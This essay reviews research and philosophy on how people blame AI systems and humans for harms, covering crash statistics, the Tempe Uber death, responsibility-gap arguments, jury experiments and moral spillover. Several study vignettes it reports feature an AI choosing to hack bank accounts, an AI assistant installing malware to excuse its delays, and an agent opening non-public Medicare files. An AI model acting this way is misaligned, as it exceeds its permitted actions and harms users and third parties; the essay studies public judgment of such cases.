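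Crash rates also do not show how much blame a driverless car deserves for any one crash. Kusano and colleagues (2025), a team of Waymo researchers, compared 56.7 million miles driven by the company's driverless cars with estimates for human drivers in the same cities. The driverless cars had 85% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries. That figure comes from the company's own staff and is based on very few crashes, because serious ones are rare. Even if it is right, a car that rarely crashes can still be badly at fault in a particular crash.

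To find a double standard outside the laboratory, researchers would need many crashes by human drivers and by automated cars, matched for speed, warning, injury and who else was at fault. They could then compare how investigators, courts and newspapers judged them. They would also have to count the crashes that nobody reported, since Franklin and colleagues note that the few crashes by automated cars get far more coverage than those by human drivers.

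## Where responsibility goes when a machine is involved

Participants in the crash experiments mostly judge one or two drivers, but a real accident can involve many more parties. On a March night in 2018, a self-driving Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. People could blame the software or Rafaela Vasquez, the safety driver who was there to take over if it failed. They could also blame Uber, which had developed the system and put it on the road, the state that allowed the tests, or Herzberg herself, who was crossing away from a crosswalk.

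The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates such accidents in the United States, divided responsibility among several parties in its 2019 findings. It put Vasquez first, because she had been looking at her phone instead of the road. It also criticised Uber's risk assessment and supervision of safety drivers, Arizona's oversight of the tests, and Herzberg's decision to cross where she did. The software had no provision for pedestrians who cross outside a crosswalk.

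Only Vasquez faced criminal charges. A county prosecutor found no basis in 2019 for charging Uber. A grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide the next year, and in 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation. Uber had settled privately with members of Herzberg's family soon after the crash.

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for cases where the human nearest the machine takes the blame for a failure they had limited control over. This protects the technology and the company behind it, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a collision to protect the people inside.

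The Tempe case fits the idea only in part. Vasquez had a duty to watch the road, and she chose to look at her phone. But people are bad at monitoring a machine that rarely needs them, and investigators faulted Uber for doing too little about this. Prosecutors may also have charged the driver rather than the company simply because one person's negligence is easier to prove than a corporation's, with or without automation.

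### The gap and the replies to it

Vasquez could have braked, but philosophers have worried more about harms that no human was in a position to prevent. In *The Responsibility Gap* (2004), Andreas Matthias starts from the principle that people are responsible for what a machine does only if they can control it and predict its behaviour. The maker or operator of an ordinary machine usually can. But a machine that learns may come to act on rules that nobody wrote and that its operator cannot inspect. If it then does harm, neither its maker nor its operator had the control that responsibility requires, and the machine itself doesn't seem a fit target for blame. This leaves a responsibility gap, in which it seems that nobody can fairly be held responsible for the harm.

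Robert Sparrow applied the argument to autonomous weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007). Suppose such a weapon deliberately bombs soldiers who have surrendered. Its programmers may have warned the army that it could choose the wrong targets, and its commander didn't choose this one. Punishing the weapon would be pointless, because it cannot suffer. Sparrow thinks a war can be just only if someone is responsible for the deaths in it, so he concludes that using these weapons would be wrong.

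John Danaher's *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap* (2016) is about punishment. When someone does serious harm, many people want the guilty party to suffer, not only to pay compensation. A legislature can make a manufacturer compensate victims even if it wasn't careless, but it can't make someone guilty in the same way. Danaher expects that as robots cause more harm, more people will want retribution and find no proper target, and he warns that they may pick a scapegoat.

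One reply is that a company that knowingly releases a system whose behaviour it cannot predict takes a risk with other people's safety, and can be held responsible for that risk even if it could not foresee the particular harm. This reply is strongest when the risk was unreasonable. If the company tested the system carefully and the benefits were large, it is less clear that the company did anything wrong, and Matthias's problem arises again.

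Daniel Tigard goes further in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021), arguing that moral responsibility is a flexible practice that can take in new kinds of entity. Besides blaming and punishing a culprit, people demand explanations, insist on repairs and change how they treat whoever or whatever did the harm. Much of this remains possible when a machine did it. Someone who shares Danaher's worry could accept all of this and still say that what people want most after a death is a culprit to blame and punish, and that this is missing.

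Experiments cannot settle the philosophers' dispute about whom people may fairly hold responsible, because they record whom people do hold responsible. Some experiments also rule out a gap by asking participants to divide 100% of the responsibility among a list of parties, which leaves them no way to say that part of it belongs to no one.

### When the AI picks the means

Carro and Lagnado let participants rate each party separately, so they could give everyone a low score. In the first study with their bank-hacking story, 50 people gave 78.4 points of blame to the AI that chose to hack and 45.0 to the user who had asked it only for money. They also rated the AI as better able to foresee the outcome, with 67.9 points compared with 38.1 for the user.

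The researchers then varied who decided what. The last two rows of the table reverse the roles, so that an AI instructs a human, who does the hacking.

| Who decided | Blame for the human | Blame for the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Human chose goal and means, AI carried them out | 86.8 | 47.5 |
| Human chose the goal, AI chose the means | 49.7 | 73.8 |
| AI chose goal and means | 49.4 | 73.2 |
| AI chose the goal, human chose the means | 93.9 | 25.9 |
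| AI chose goal and means, human carried them out | 87.1 | 57.3 |

Participants put most of the blame on whoever chose the hacking, except when a human carried out an AI's plan. In that case, they still blamed the human more than the AI. Who chose the hacking also seems to have affected ratings of foresight. Participants rated the AI's ability to foresee the outcome at 52.0 when the user ordered the hacking and 68.9 when the AI thought of it, although the AI did the same thing to the same accounts in both cases.

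When a user asked an AI only for money and the AI committed a crime, participants assigned the user about 50 points of responsibility. With the roles reversed, the AI that asked for money got about 26. The two figures come from separately recruited groups, but the difference is large, and it suggests that people hold users more responsible for what an AI does than they hold an AI for what a human does.

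In *The Double Standard of Ownership* (Washington and Friedman, 2025), 179 Americans read about a robot, a pet or a human security guard attacking a man in a fenced garden. When the man was a confused elderly neighbour, participants blamed the robot's owner more than the robot, by about one point on a seven-point scale. When he was a criminal, they praised the owner less than the robot. The results for the pet and its owner were much the same, but participants blamed the security guard more than his employer.

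Carro and Lagnado also tested stories that mention more parties. In one, the AI's developer had skipped the security tests that could have revealed the danger. Participants thought the developer caused the harm about as much as the AI did, and their ratings of the user fell, even though this user had also left the system unsupervised. Their ratings of the AI barely changed. By contrast, the engineers in Chen and Xie's study changed what people thought the robot itself should do.

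In a further version, the researchers added no other human but described the AI as two components, a language model that planned the hacking and a tool that carried it out. The user's blame fell from 49.7 to 28.2, although the user had done the same thing. A company could therefore change how people judge its customers by describing its product as a chain of separate agents, without changing the product.

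### An AI with a name and a guitar

In 2020, Stanford's medical centre left nearly all of its more than 1,300 resident physicians out of the first round of Covid vaccinations. Its leaders apologised and pointed to a "very complex" algorithm, and some protesting doctors chanted "Algorithm sucks". Joo, in *It's the AI's fault, not mine* (2024), uses the episode to ask whether an AI makes a better scapegoat when people see a humanlike mind in it.

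In the first of three studies, 180 people read about wrongs based on real incidents, such as photo software that labelled Black people as gorillas. They divided the responsibility between the AI, its programmer, the company and the government. People who rated the AI one point higher on a seven-point scale of perceived mind assigned it, on average, 3.8 percentage points more of the responsibility and assigned the company about 3 points less.

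Joo then tried to change how much mind people saw in an AI. In the third study, an AI showed violent videos to a small child. Half of the 101 participants read that it was called Tony, could make intentional decisions and liked to play the guitar. They gave the AI a larger share of the responsibility, and the company a smaller one, than the other participants did. Both differences were only just significant, with p-values of 0.04 and 0.045. Joo used one-tailed tests, which count only a difference in the predicted direction. The usual two-tailed tests would give about 0.09 for each.

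The evidence that a humanlike AI protects people from blame is weaker than the evidence that it attracts blame. When participants must divide 100% of the blame, giving more to the AI means giving less to someone else. In the second study, participants rated each party separately, and the humanlike AI got 0.66 points more blame on a seven-point scale, but nobody else got reliably less. The company was the only party that ever got less blame when the AI was humanlike, and in every study the AI got less blame than the humans and organisations did.

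Joo collected the data in early 2022, when the AI's name (Tony) and hobby (guitar) were an obvious fiction. Even with these details, participants rated the AI's mind at only about 3 out of 7. Current chatbots converse fluently and call themselves "I", which may be a stronger cue of a mind than a name and a hobby, but nobody has repeated the experiment with them.

### When the machine is a colleague

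*AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) reports what looks like the opposite of Carro and Lagnado's result. Participants read about a bank employee who processes loans with either an AI system or another human. An audit later finds that the team has done something wrong, such as discriminating against applicants, but it doesn't identify which member did it.

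Across four studies, about 1,800 participants assigned the human 7 to 13 more points of responsibility out of 100 when the colleague was an AI than when it was another human. In the second study, the team had falsified clients' financial information, and the employee got 64.6 points with an AI colleague and 51.4 with a human one. The increase was about as large when the mistake was a harmless mix-up of file numbers.

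Nyilasy and colleagues think people see the AI as having less freedom to act, and so assume the human made the decisions that mattered. Ratings of autonomy statistically accounted for about 5 points of the 12-point difference between the second study's two kinds of team. But participants rated autonomy after assigning responsibility, so their judgments of responsibility may have shaped their autonomy ratings. The researchers also did not preregister the studies (publish their hypotheses and planned analysis in advance).

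Carro and Lagnado compared an AI with its user in the same story, while Nyilasy and colleagues compared a human who works with an AI to a human who works with another human. These are separate comparisons, so a person can be held more responsible when working with an AI than when working with another human, whether or not the AI is held more responsible than the person.

The stories also differ in whether readers know who made the choice. Carro and Lagnado tell readers that the AI chose to hack the banks, while in the loan story nobody knows who falsified the documents. When the facts don't show who made the choice, people may rely on their general belief that humans decide and machines assist. This would explain both results, and it fits the finding that the user gets most of the blame for ordering the hacking. A direct test would use the loan story and vary whether the audit identifies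 the culprit.

Nyilasy and colleagues also mention "responsibility abundance", the philosopher Maximilian Kiener's term for cases where so many parties could be responsible that it is hard to divide the responsibility among them. The audited bank fits this description better than it fits Matthias's. At least two parties could have prevented the harm, but there is no record of what each of them did.

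### One's own wrongs and other people's

People have a motive to blame a machine when they are in trouble themselves. Dong and Bocian (2024), in *Responsibility gaps and self-interest bias*, tested this in three studies with 1,259 participants. In the first, participants imagined that either they or someone called Alex had set a self-driving Tesla to its "Assertive" mode and that the car had then hit a pedestrian. On a scale from −50 to 50, they judged themselves at −32.6 and Alex at −36.0. They also attributed slightly more agency to the car when they had chosen the setting themselves.

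The second study gave people an adviser they could blame for their decisions. The participant or a stranger consulted Delphi, an AI that makes moral judgments, then kept $8 of a $10 sum and gave a partner $2.

| Delphi's opinion of the $8/$2 split | Judgment of oneself | Judgment of a stranger |
|---|---|---|
| Ethical | −11.6 | −20.8 |
| Unethical | −18.2 | −12.9 |

With Delphi's approval, people judged themselves more leniently than the stranger. When they had ignored its objection, they judged themselves more harshly.

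Dong and Bocian conclude that people attribute more responsibility to an AI for their own wrongs than for other people's. But they never asked participants how responsible the AI was. They inferred responsibility from the car's perceived agency in the first study and from whether the advice matched the choice in the second. They also didn't compare the AI with a human adviser, so people may use any adviser's approval this way.

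In the last study by Nyilasy and colleagues, some of the 601 participants judged themselves and others judged another employee. With an AI colleague, they assigned 55.6 points of responsibility to themselves and 64.1 to the other employee. With a human colleague, the figures were 45.3 and 55.1. People went easier on themselves by 8.5 points with the AI and 9.8 with the human, so they shifted responsibility onto the AI about as readily as onto a person. They still accepted more responsibility when their colleague was an AI. A machine may be a tempting excuse but not an especially good one, which would also fit the earlier finding that people hold wrongdoers more responsible after an AI's advice than after a human's.

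### A leaked manuscript

Courts must divide responsibility so that it adds up to 100%, and they cannot assign any of it to the machine. Nguyen and colleagues studied what happens to the AI's share by asking their 199 mock jurors, who each judged two cases, to divide the fault twice. The first time, jurors could assign fault to the victim, the user, the company that deployed the AI, and the AI. The researchers then told them that an AI is not a legal person and asked them to divide the fault among the other three.

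In one case, an author with a $100,000 book deal emails his unpublished novel to some friends. One of them, an editor, uploads it to an AI system to generate his feedback. The company that runs the system trains it on users' uploads unless they opt out, and the system later reproduces long passages for strangers, who post them online. The publisher cancels the deal, and the author sues the editor and the company.

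Jurors gave the AI some of the fault in about 40% of their judgments of this case. Three of them first assigned 10% to the author, 40% to the company, 35% to the editor and 15% to the AI, then disagreed about where the AI's 15% should go. The table shows their second answers and what these would mean for the author under a common pair of American rules, where a victim's own fault reduces the award and each defendant pays only for its own share. The sums are calculated from the jurors' percentages, which they gave before learning any rules about payment.

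| Juror | Author's fault | Company's fault | Editor's fault | Author's full award | Author's award if the editor cannot pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10% | 55% | 35% | $90,000 | $55,000 |
| Second | 12% | 47% | 41% | $88,000 | $47,000 |
| Third | 25% | 30% | 45% | $75,000 | $30,000 |

The first juror gave the AI's whole share to the company. The second divided it among the other parties in proportion to their existing shares. The third moved all 15 points to the author and another 10 from the company to the editor. Under the third juror's split, the author gets $75,000, the same amount he would have got if nobody had paid for the AI's share.

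Other rules would change these sums a great deal. Under joint and several liability, the author could collect his full award from the company even if the editor had no money. Under contributory negligence, a victim who is even 1% at fault gets nothing, so all three jurors would have awarded the author nothing.

Nguyen and colleagues call the shift of the AI's share of blame to the victim or user "blame leakage", and how common it is depends on the baseline. If the company ought to absorb the AI's whole share, blame leaked in 71 of the 97 judgments that had put fault on the AI (73%), and the second juror's answer counts as a leak. If the neutral response is to raise everyone's share in proportion, blame leaked in 26 of 95 (27%).

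The lower figure is better evidence that jurors come to blame the victim or the user more, because it doesn't assume that the company should be held responsible for everything the AI did. But some jurors may simply have changed their minds when they divided the fault a second time. The researchers cannot say how many, because they had no comparison group that divided the fault twice with the AI on the list both times.

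Two legal arguments support holding the company fully responsible. One compares the AI to an employee, since employers generally have to pay for harm their employees negligently cause at work. The other compares it to a product, since some legal systems make producers pay for defects without proof of carelessness. European Union law will do so for AI products released from 9 December 2026. One juror in another case reached the same conclusion without a legal argument: "If a machine cannot be held accountable, then its creator should bear the burden."

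Jurors who saw more of a mind in the AI systems they used every day were hardly more likely to blame the AI in the case. The correlations were 0.12 for agency and 0.11 for experience, and both could be due to chance. Joo found a clearer link, but she asked how much of a mind people saw in the AI in the story. Someone may see little mind in a familiar chatbot and still think a system that leaks a novel was careless.

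In a final round, the jurors learned how their percentages of fault would determine what each party paid. Few then moved a party across a threshold that decides who pays. One who did raised the company's share of fault for the leaked novel from 10% to 51%, the exact point at which the company could have to pay the editor's share too. The juror explained the change by assuming that the company had led the editor to believe his data was safe, a detail that was not in the case.

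The researchers propose joint and several liability for companies and users who deploy or use generative AI carelessly. This would protect the author from an editor who cannot pay, but not from jurors who shift fault to the author himself. In 23 of the 97 judgments, the fault shifted from the AI went only to the victim. Real juries might also divide fault differently. They hear evidence and argue with one another, while these participants, all with at least a bachelor's degree, read a paragraph and decided alone.

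### The agent in the headline

In 2026, an OpenAI agent opened non-public files on a portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Headlines named the agent, and OpenAI answered to parliament.

A headline about an agent identifies what carried out the act, much as Carro and Lagnado's participants did when they rated the AI as the main cause of the hacking. Readers can accept such a headline without excusing the company. Tigard's view fits the rest of the episode, since parliament could demand an explanation from OpenAI without first deciding whether the AI was a moral agent. But explaining what happened is a milder form of responsibility than compensating the people affected or accepting punishment, and a company can do it without admitting fault.

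## How suspicion spreads from one AI system to all of them

People who don't blame an agent for what it has done may still be suspicious of what it, or others like it, will do next. Someone may think a robotaxi can't be blamed for a crash because it is only a machine, and still never get into one again. People take less offence at discrimination by an algorithm than by a person, but they may not expect the next algorithm to be any fairer.

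### Distrust before anything goes wrong

People are wary of letting machines make moral decisions even when no machine has done anything wrong. *People are averse to machines making moral decisions* (Bigman and Gray, 2018) reports nine studies with participants from the United States and Canada. In most, participants read about a human or a computer making a decision and rated how acceptable it was for that agent to make it. The table shows the average ratings on a five-point scale.

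| Decision | Human | Machine |
|---|---|---|
| Life-and-death choices while driving | 4.33 | 2.80 |
| Granting parole | 3.42 | 1.80 |
| Drone strike on a terrorist | 3.53 | 1.90 |
| Risky surgery on a child, who dies | 2.81 | 1.91 |
| The same surgery on a child, who recovers | 3.43 | 2.71 |

Participants rated the machines as less able to think than the humans and hardly able to feel. These ratings statistically accounted for part of the gap in acceptability in some studies and all of it in others. The link is a correlation, however, and some of the stories explicitly described the computer as lacking compassion. The gap remained when Bigman and Gray left out that description.

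Some of this aversion may come from a belief that the decision is not a machine's to make, even if the machine would decide well. If people only feared that a computer would decide badly, good results should reassure them, but the gap remained when the child recovered. One success proves little, so another experiment gave the computer's or the doctor's success rate as either 75% or 95%. Participants who rated only one agent found the computer no more acceptable at 95% than at 75%.

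The success rate did matter when people compared a doctor and a computer directly. Only 7% chose the computer when both succeeded 75% of the time, but 72% chose it when its rate was 95% and the doctor's was 75%. People also found the computer more acceptable when it only gave advice. Of 100 people, 64 wanted the doctor to decide with the computer's advice, 32 wanted the doctor alone and 4 wanted the computer alone. Giving the computer an expressive voice and having it claim emotions made it seem slightly more able to feel, but no more acceptable. Bigman and Gray suspect that these changes also made it eerie.

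These participants were imagining supercomputers, several years before most people had used a chatbot. *Do Consumers Accept AIs as Moral Compliance Agents?* by Nyilasy, Hito and colleagues (2026) tests an AI with a narrower job. A company appoints either an executive or an AI called Evalu8 to check that the company follows ethical rules, such as a ban on forced labour. Participants were somewhat more willing to buy the company's shoes when the AI did the checking (4.88 out of 7, compared with 4.53). In a similar story about a bank, they suspected the AI less of ulterior motives (3.02 compared with 4.36). People can evidently trust a machine more than a human when they are worried about greed.

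This trust is weaker when the machine has to decide what the rules should be. In the last study, 302 people said whether an AI or a human would produce more ethical outcomes, on a scale where 0 favoured the human and 100 the AI. The average was 46.9 for enforcing existing rules, close to neutral, and 34.5 for making moral decisions. The aversion that Bigman and Gray found seems to have persisted since chatbots arrived, although Evalu8, like their supercomputers, is fictional.

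Nyilasy and colleagues also told some participants that the AI or the executive had previously put profit ahead of ethics. Willingness to buy fell by about 1.4 points for the AI and 1.3 for the executive, so a bad record hurt both almost equally. Because the record was the agent's own, this result doesn't show whether one agent's record also counts against others.

### One bad assistant

Moral spillover is the spread of a moral judgment from one individual to the group it belongs to. Earlier research found it among humans, for instance when people hold a criminal's blood relatives partly responsible for the crime. Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis (2025) tested in *The AI Double Standard* whether it also happens with AI.

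In the story, an assistant's department has an important deadline. The assistant installs malicious software on company equipment, planning to use the damage as an excuse for falling behind. This disrupts everyone's work, and many employees are scolded for poor performance. In a neutral version, the assistant installs ordinary software and the day passes normally. The assistant is a chatbot in some copies of the story and a human in others.

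Participants then rated both the assistant and its whole group on how likely they were to do immoral things, such as breaking the law against an authority's orders. These ratings are a fairly direct measure of suspicion. They used a seven-point scale, and higher numbers in the table mean more suspicion. In Study 1, with about 720 Americans, the assistant had no name and the group was either chatbot assistants or human personal assistants. In Study 2, with 684, the assistant was called Ezal and the groups were "AIs, in general" and "humans, in general".

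| Study | Who was rated | After ordinary work | After sabotage | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The chatbot | 2.63 | 4.53 | 1.90 |
| 1 | Chatbot assistants | 2.74 | 3.93 | 1.19 |
| 1 | The human | 2.67 | 5.30 | 2.63 |
| 1 | Human assistants | 2.67 | 3.49 | 0.82 |
| 2 | Ezal, an AI | 2.38 | 5.17 | 2.79 |
| 2 | All AIs | 2.51 | 3.61 | 1.10 |
| 2 | Ezal, a human | 2.70 | 5.58 | 2.88 |
| 2 | All humans | 4.05 | 4.15 | 0.10 |

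In Study 1, suspicion spread to both chatbots and human assistants. It rose more for chatbots, but the difference fell just short of significance (p = 0.07). In Study 2, suspicion spread to AIs but not detectably to humans. Participants also became less inclined to think that AIs deserve moral concern, with ratings falling from 4.28 to 3.65. The fall for humans was smaller and could easily be due to chance.

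Manoli and colleagues conclude that people judge AIs more harshly than humans when one of them does wrong. This is true only of how much opinions changed. Even after the sabotage, participants thought AIs in general less likely to act immorally than humans in general. Their opinion of humans was low from the start, and a human's sabotage hardly changed it.

Manoli and colleagues write that participants judged the individual AI assistant more harshly than the human one in Study 1 and less harshly in Study 2. To explain the reversal, they suggest that the name may have made the AI more relatable, or that people had particular expectations of chatbots. But the averages they report for Study 1 show that participants judged the human more harshly, with the saboteur scoring 4.53 as a chatbot and 5.30 as a human. If those averages are correct, participants judged the individual AI less harshly in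 both studies and there was no reversal. Either way, people can judge one AI less harshly than one human and still hold its act against more of its kind.

It is also unclear why the human spillover disappeared in Study 2, because the researchers changed three things at once: they named the assistant, widened the groups and asked everyone to rate both humans and AIs. They think the wider human group seemed too varied for one member to represent it, while AIs still seemed much alike, but they did not test this. They also excluded about 18% of the people they recruited for misidentifying the assistant as a human or an AI, so the results come from unusually careful readers. Participants answered straight after reading the story, so the studies don't show whether their suspicion lasted until the next day.

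### Another state's algorithm

Research on honest mistakes offers better evidence on whether AIs seem alike to people. *Algorithmic Transference* (Longoni, Cian and Kyung, 2023) reports 13 studies with 3,724 participants, mostly about government benefits. One used the real case of Tammy Dobbs, an Arkansas woman with cerebral palsy whose home care fell from 56 hours a week to 32 after the state had an algorithm recalculate it. Participants read that either an algorithm or a person had done the recalculation, then rated how likely an algorithm, or a person, working for Kentucky was to get such calculations wrong. The average rating was 5.32 out of 7 for the algorithm and 4.84 for the person.

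The gap was about the same among people who worked or had trained in computing and high technology. In another study, people's scores on a test of knowledge about algorithms made no detectable difference.

Unlike Manoli's studies, these have no baseline, because every participant read about a failure. Participants might have rated Kentucky's algorithm as more error-prone even without reading about one. The human version can also be hard to believe. In one story, a single person miscalculates benefits for people across the United Kingdom, and readers may well have treated this as a freak case.

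The strongest reply comes from an experiment in which some participants also read that states use different contractors and that their algorithms have very little in common. This information lowered the expected failure of the second algorithm from 5.28 to 4.64, which was no longer reliably different from the 4.45 for a person. If participants had simply thought that algorithms are bad at this work, the information should have had less effect.

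In another experiment, a human made the final decision with the second algorithm's help. Expected failure fell from 5.39 to 4.30, slightly below the 4.60 for a person working alone. This agrees with Bigman and Gray's result for the doctor with a computer adviser. It also means that an agency could calm the public by announcing human oversight, whether or not the overseer catches many errors. In Tempe, for example, the safety driver was there to oversee the car but did not prevent the crash.

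Unwarranted suspicion could keep families from getting benefits, even if their own state's system works well. Parents who read that an algorithm had miscalculated family benefits in Michigan said they would be less likely to apply in their own state, if they needed the money and an algorithm calculated benefits there, than parents who read the same about a person. The average reluctance was 3.97 out of 7 for the algorithm and 2.93 for the person, though Longoni and colleagues measured intentions rather than actual applications.

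### What one failure says about the next system

Whether people are wrong to generalise from one AI system to another depends on how much the two have in common. People can infer little about others from one person's wrongdoing. But a company can run thousands of copies of one AI model, and the copies share their dispositions because they are the same software. In this respect, judging one copy by another is more like judging a person by what they did on another day than by what a colleague did.

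A calculation with invented numbers shows how much this matters. Suppose that 10% of assistants, human or AI, are risky and the rest are safe. Given an opportunity like the one in Manoli's story, a risky assistant commits sabotage 45% of the time and a safe one 5% of the time. Among 1,000 assistants, 45 of the 100 risky ones commit sabotage, and so do 45 of the 900 safe ones. Before we know anything about an assistant, the chance that it will commit sabotage is therefore 90 in 1,000, or 9%.

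If an assistant commits sabotage, the chance that it will do so again is 25%. This is halfway between 45% for a risky saboteur and 5% for a safe one, since half of all saboteurs are of each type. The chance is also 25% for every copy of the assistant, but it stays at 9% for an unrelated person.

Most other AI systems fall somewhere in between. Let *s* be the probability that a second system has the first one's disposition because of their common origin. Otherwise, its disposition is independent of the first one's. The chance that it will commit sabotage is then:

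*s* × 25% + (1 − *s*) × 9%

| Who comes next | *s* | Chance of sabotage |
|---|---|---|
| Another copy of the same model | 1 | 25% |
| A later model from the same developer | 0.5 | 17% |
| A model from a different developer | 0.25 | 13% |
| An unrelated person | 0 | 9% |

The argument for generalising is therefore much weaker for systems that are not copies. Different developers use different data, training methods and safeguards, and a developer that learns of a fault may remove it from its next model. Longoni and colleagues point out that government agencies either build their own systems or hire various contractors, so the systems are unlikely to be similar. But *s* is probably not zero even for rival developers' systems, since the developers may train on much of the same text and borrow one another's methods. Even copies can behave differently if their users give them different instructions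 or tools, so the 25% is only a starting point.

In this model, *s* is also the share of the increased suspicion of one agent that should carry over to the next. The rise from 9% to 13% for the next agent is a quarter of the rise from 9% to 25% for the first. This share can also be calculated from the averages in Manoli's studies. In Study 2, suspicion of Ezal the AI rose by 2.79 points and suspicion of all AIs rose by 1.10, so about 39% carried over, compared with 3% for humans. In Study 1, 63% carried over for chatbots and 31% for human assistants.

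These percentages are only suggestive, because a rating on a seven-point scale is not a probability. Still, 39% looks high for every AI in existence, including spam filters and chess programs, though it would be reasonable for models from one developer. Participants may have taken "AIs, in general" to mean a handful of similar chatbots, in which case their answers were more sensible than they look.

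People could also have good reason to generalise about AIs, whether or not they are copies, because they know less about AIs than about humans. The calculation assumed that everyone knows how common risky assistants are, but someone who doesn't know has to estimate it from the cases they have seen. If they have seen 1 wrong in 11 cases, another wrong should raise their estimate from 9% to 17%, but if they have seen 100 in 1,100, their estimate should hardly change. Adults have a lifetime's evidence about humans and much less about AI systems. Most also know few personal assistants, which might be why suspicion spread to human assistants in Study 1 but not to all humans in Study 2.

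Manoli and colleagues also suggest that people lack the experience to have settled views of AI. If so, suspicion should spread less as people use more systems, and it should already spread less among those who have used many. The similar results for technology workers are slight evidence against this explanation, though people can know about computers without having watched many welfare algorithms at work.

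Researchers could better test whether people generalise too much by telling participants that the second system was a copy of the first, a later model from the same developer or a rival's product. If participants became almost as suspicious of the rival's product as of the copy, that would be good evidence that they were overgeneralising.

People may also generalise too far from one kind of failure to another. Marginal Revolution's *How badly do humans misjudge AIs?* (2024) quotes the abstract of a study in which people assumed that whatever is hard for humans is hard for AI. When an AI failed at something easy for humans, they concluded too readily that it would do badly in general. Moral failures may have a similar effect. Manoli's measure of suspicion averages ratings for six kinds of wrongdoing, including cruelty, cheating and disloyalty, and participants gave higher ratings after a single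 act of workplace sabotage. A person who sabotages colleagues to hide their own delays may well be untrustworthy in other ways, but this is much less clear for an AI, whose faults need not occur in the same combinations as a human's.

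## Whether the difference in treatment is justified

An old principle in ethics is that we should judge like cases alike. On its own, this principle does little to settle whether people should judge humans and machines differently, because a human and a machine always differ in some way. For example, someone who blames a robotaxi more than a taxi driver for the same crash can always point out that a computer was driving the robotaxi.

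The principle is more useful as a test. Anyone who wants to judge the two agents differently has to name the difference between them, show that it is relevant to the kind of judgment in question, and apply the same standard to humans who are like the AI in that respect. For example, some of the care home residents said that people could ask a human nurse for her reasons, but not the robot they imagined. That is relevant to who may force medicine on a patient, since someone who hears the reasons can accept them or point out a mistake. But a human nurse who doesn't speak the patient's language can't explain herself to him either. If the residents would object to the robot but not to her, the missing explanation is not their real reason for objecting.

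One weakness of the comparison with humans is that people don't always treat one another fairly. *Who is responsible?*, a 2025 paper on robot errors and blame, cites the philosopher Manne's point that resentment and similar reactions often follow differences in power and keep vulnerable groups in line. If a hospital excuses tired doctors but not tired cleaners, treating a robot like either group doesn't make the treatment fair. The test therefore has to compare how people judge the machine with how they ought to judge humans.

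### Blame as a demand for an answer

One argument for blaming machines less draws on P. F. Strawson's essay *Freedom and Resentment* (1962). Strawson called resentment, gratitude and other responses to the good or ill will people show one another "reactive attitudes". Someone who resents another person takes the participant stance, treating that person as a member of the moral community who owes others some regard. Someone who takes the objective stance sees the other as something to manage, treat or train.

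Resentment can be misplaced for two kinds of reasons. A man who treads on your hand because somebody pushed him has an excuse, but he is still the kind of being you could resent. A toddler who does it is exempt because he can't yet understand what you would be demanding of him. The argument about AI is that a machine is exempt in the same way, because blame calls on someone to understand a moral demand and answer it, and a machine can do neither.

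If that is true of the machine, the argument passes the test, since people already exempt toddlers from blame for the same reason. But the argument is only about blame, and does not settle whether the act was wrong or whether anyone should let the machine continue.

It is harder to say whether current systems are responsible for what they do, because a chatbot can give reasons for its actions and apologise. Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, denies that this makes a language model responsible. The model calculates how likely each possible next piece of text is and typically picks one by a weighted random draw. Keshet argues that this draw is not a choice and that the model's words are not its own commitments. He also thinks the words have meaning only because people use them to refer to things, as they do with marks on a map, whereas a responsible agent's thoughts have meaning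 of their own.

Part of this argument is difficult to apply consistently. Keshet says that probabilities learned from data fully characterise how a model operates. But if neuroscientists could one day describe a human brain just as completely, few people would conclude that no human had ever deserved blame. The argument therefore depends on the claim that human thoughts have a kind of meaning that a model's outputs lack. Functionalists, who think that having a mind depends on how a system works rather than what it is made of, reject that claim. Keshet replies to them, but the dispute is much older than language models.

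Appealing to free will doesn't avoid the problem. The Open University, in a course on Strawson, tentatively reserves reactive attitudes for beings that can choose freely. It also notes that asking what free choice requires could lead back to the free will debate he wanted to get beyond.

*Asymmetric Communication* (2026) describes two camps in the wider literature. On accommodating views, a sufficiently complex AI system could in principle be a moral agent. On sceptical views, current systems are not moral agents, for example because they lack consciousness or cannot act for reasons. Someone can consistently believe both that a machine could qualify and that none has yet.

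*Responsibility gaps and the reactive attitudes* defends the objective stance towards AI in three senses of responsibility: whether an act expresses the agent's character, whether others can ask the agent to justify it, and whether they can fairly hold it against the agent. On this view, people can exempt AI from responsibility without changing how they ordinarily hold one another responsible. *Rage Against the Machine* (2023), on the Blog of the APA, casts some doubt on this exemption. It questions whether people who are angry at a machine are always really angry at its designers, and whether anger at the machine itself is irrational.

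### Blaming something that cannot listen

Altehenger and Menges (2024), in *The Point of Blaming AI Systems*, ask whether blaming an AI system would do any good, leaving aside whether it can deserve blame. They don't think blame would serve as retribution, because they doubt that harming the guilty is good in itself and see little in current systems that blame could harm. Blame might one day change a machine's behaviour, if engineers built it to recognise blame and learn from it.

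Other benefits of blame don't depend on the machine. Suppose a self-driving car prioritizes getting its passengers home quickly over pedestrians' safety. People who blame the car stand up for pedestrians, show others what they value, and start a conversation about how cars should drive. Altehenger and Menges point out that people get the same benefits from condemning slaveholders who died long ago.

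The comparison with the dead is imperfect because a slaveholder could once have understood the accusation. The example shows that blame doesn't need a living listener, but not that it can be aimed at something that could never have understood it. The argument also seems to permit blaming a two-year-old whenever this would send other people a useful signal. Altehenger and Menges can reply that they claim only that there is some reason to blame, which other reasons may outweigh. The obvious reason not to blame the child is that it would hurt him. The lack of feeling that makes revenge on a machine pointless also removes this objection to blaming it.

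A better objection is that people may be blaming the wrong party. The company chose the car's priorities, or at least released it with them, and can change them. If people can protest just as well by blaming the company, they gain little by blaming the car, and they may excuse the company by doing so.

### Tools, mindless agents and relationships

The computer scientist Joanna Bryson holds that AI systems are tools and that blaming them is a mistake. People design them, own them and decide where to use them, so people should answer for the results. Blaming the machine instead helps its builders avoid responsibility. Even if engineers could build a machine that qualified as a moral agent, doing so would be their choice, and she thinks they would do better not to.

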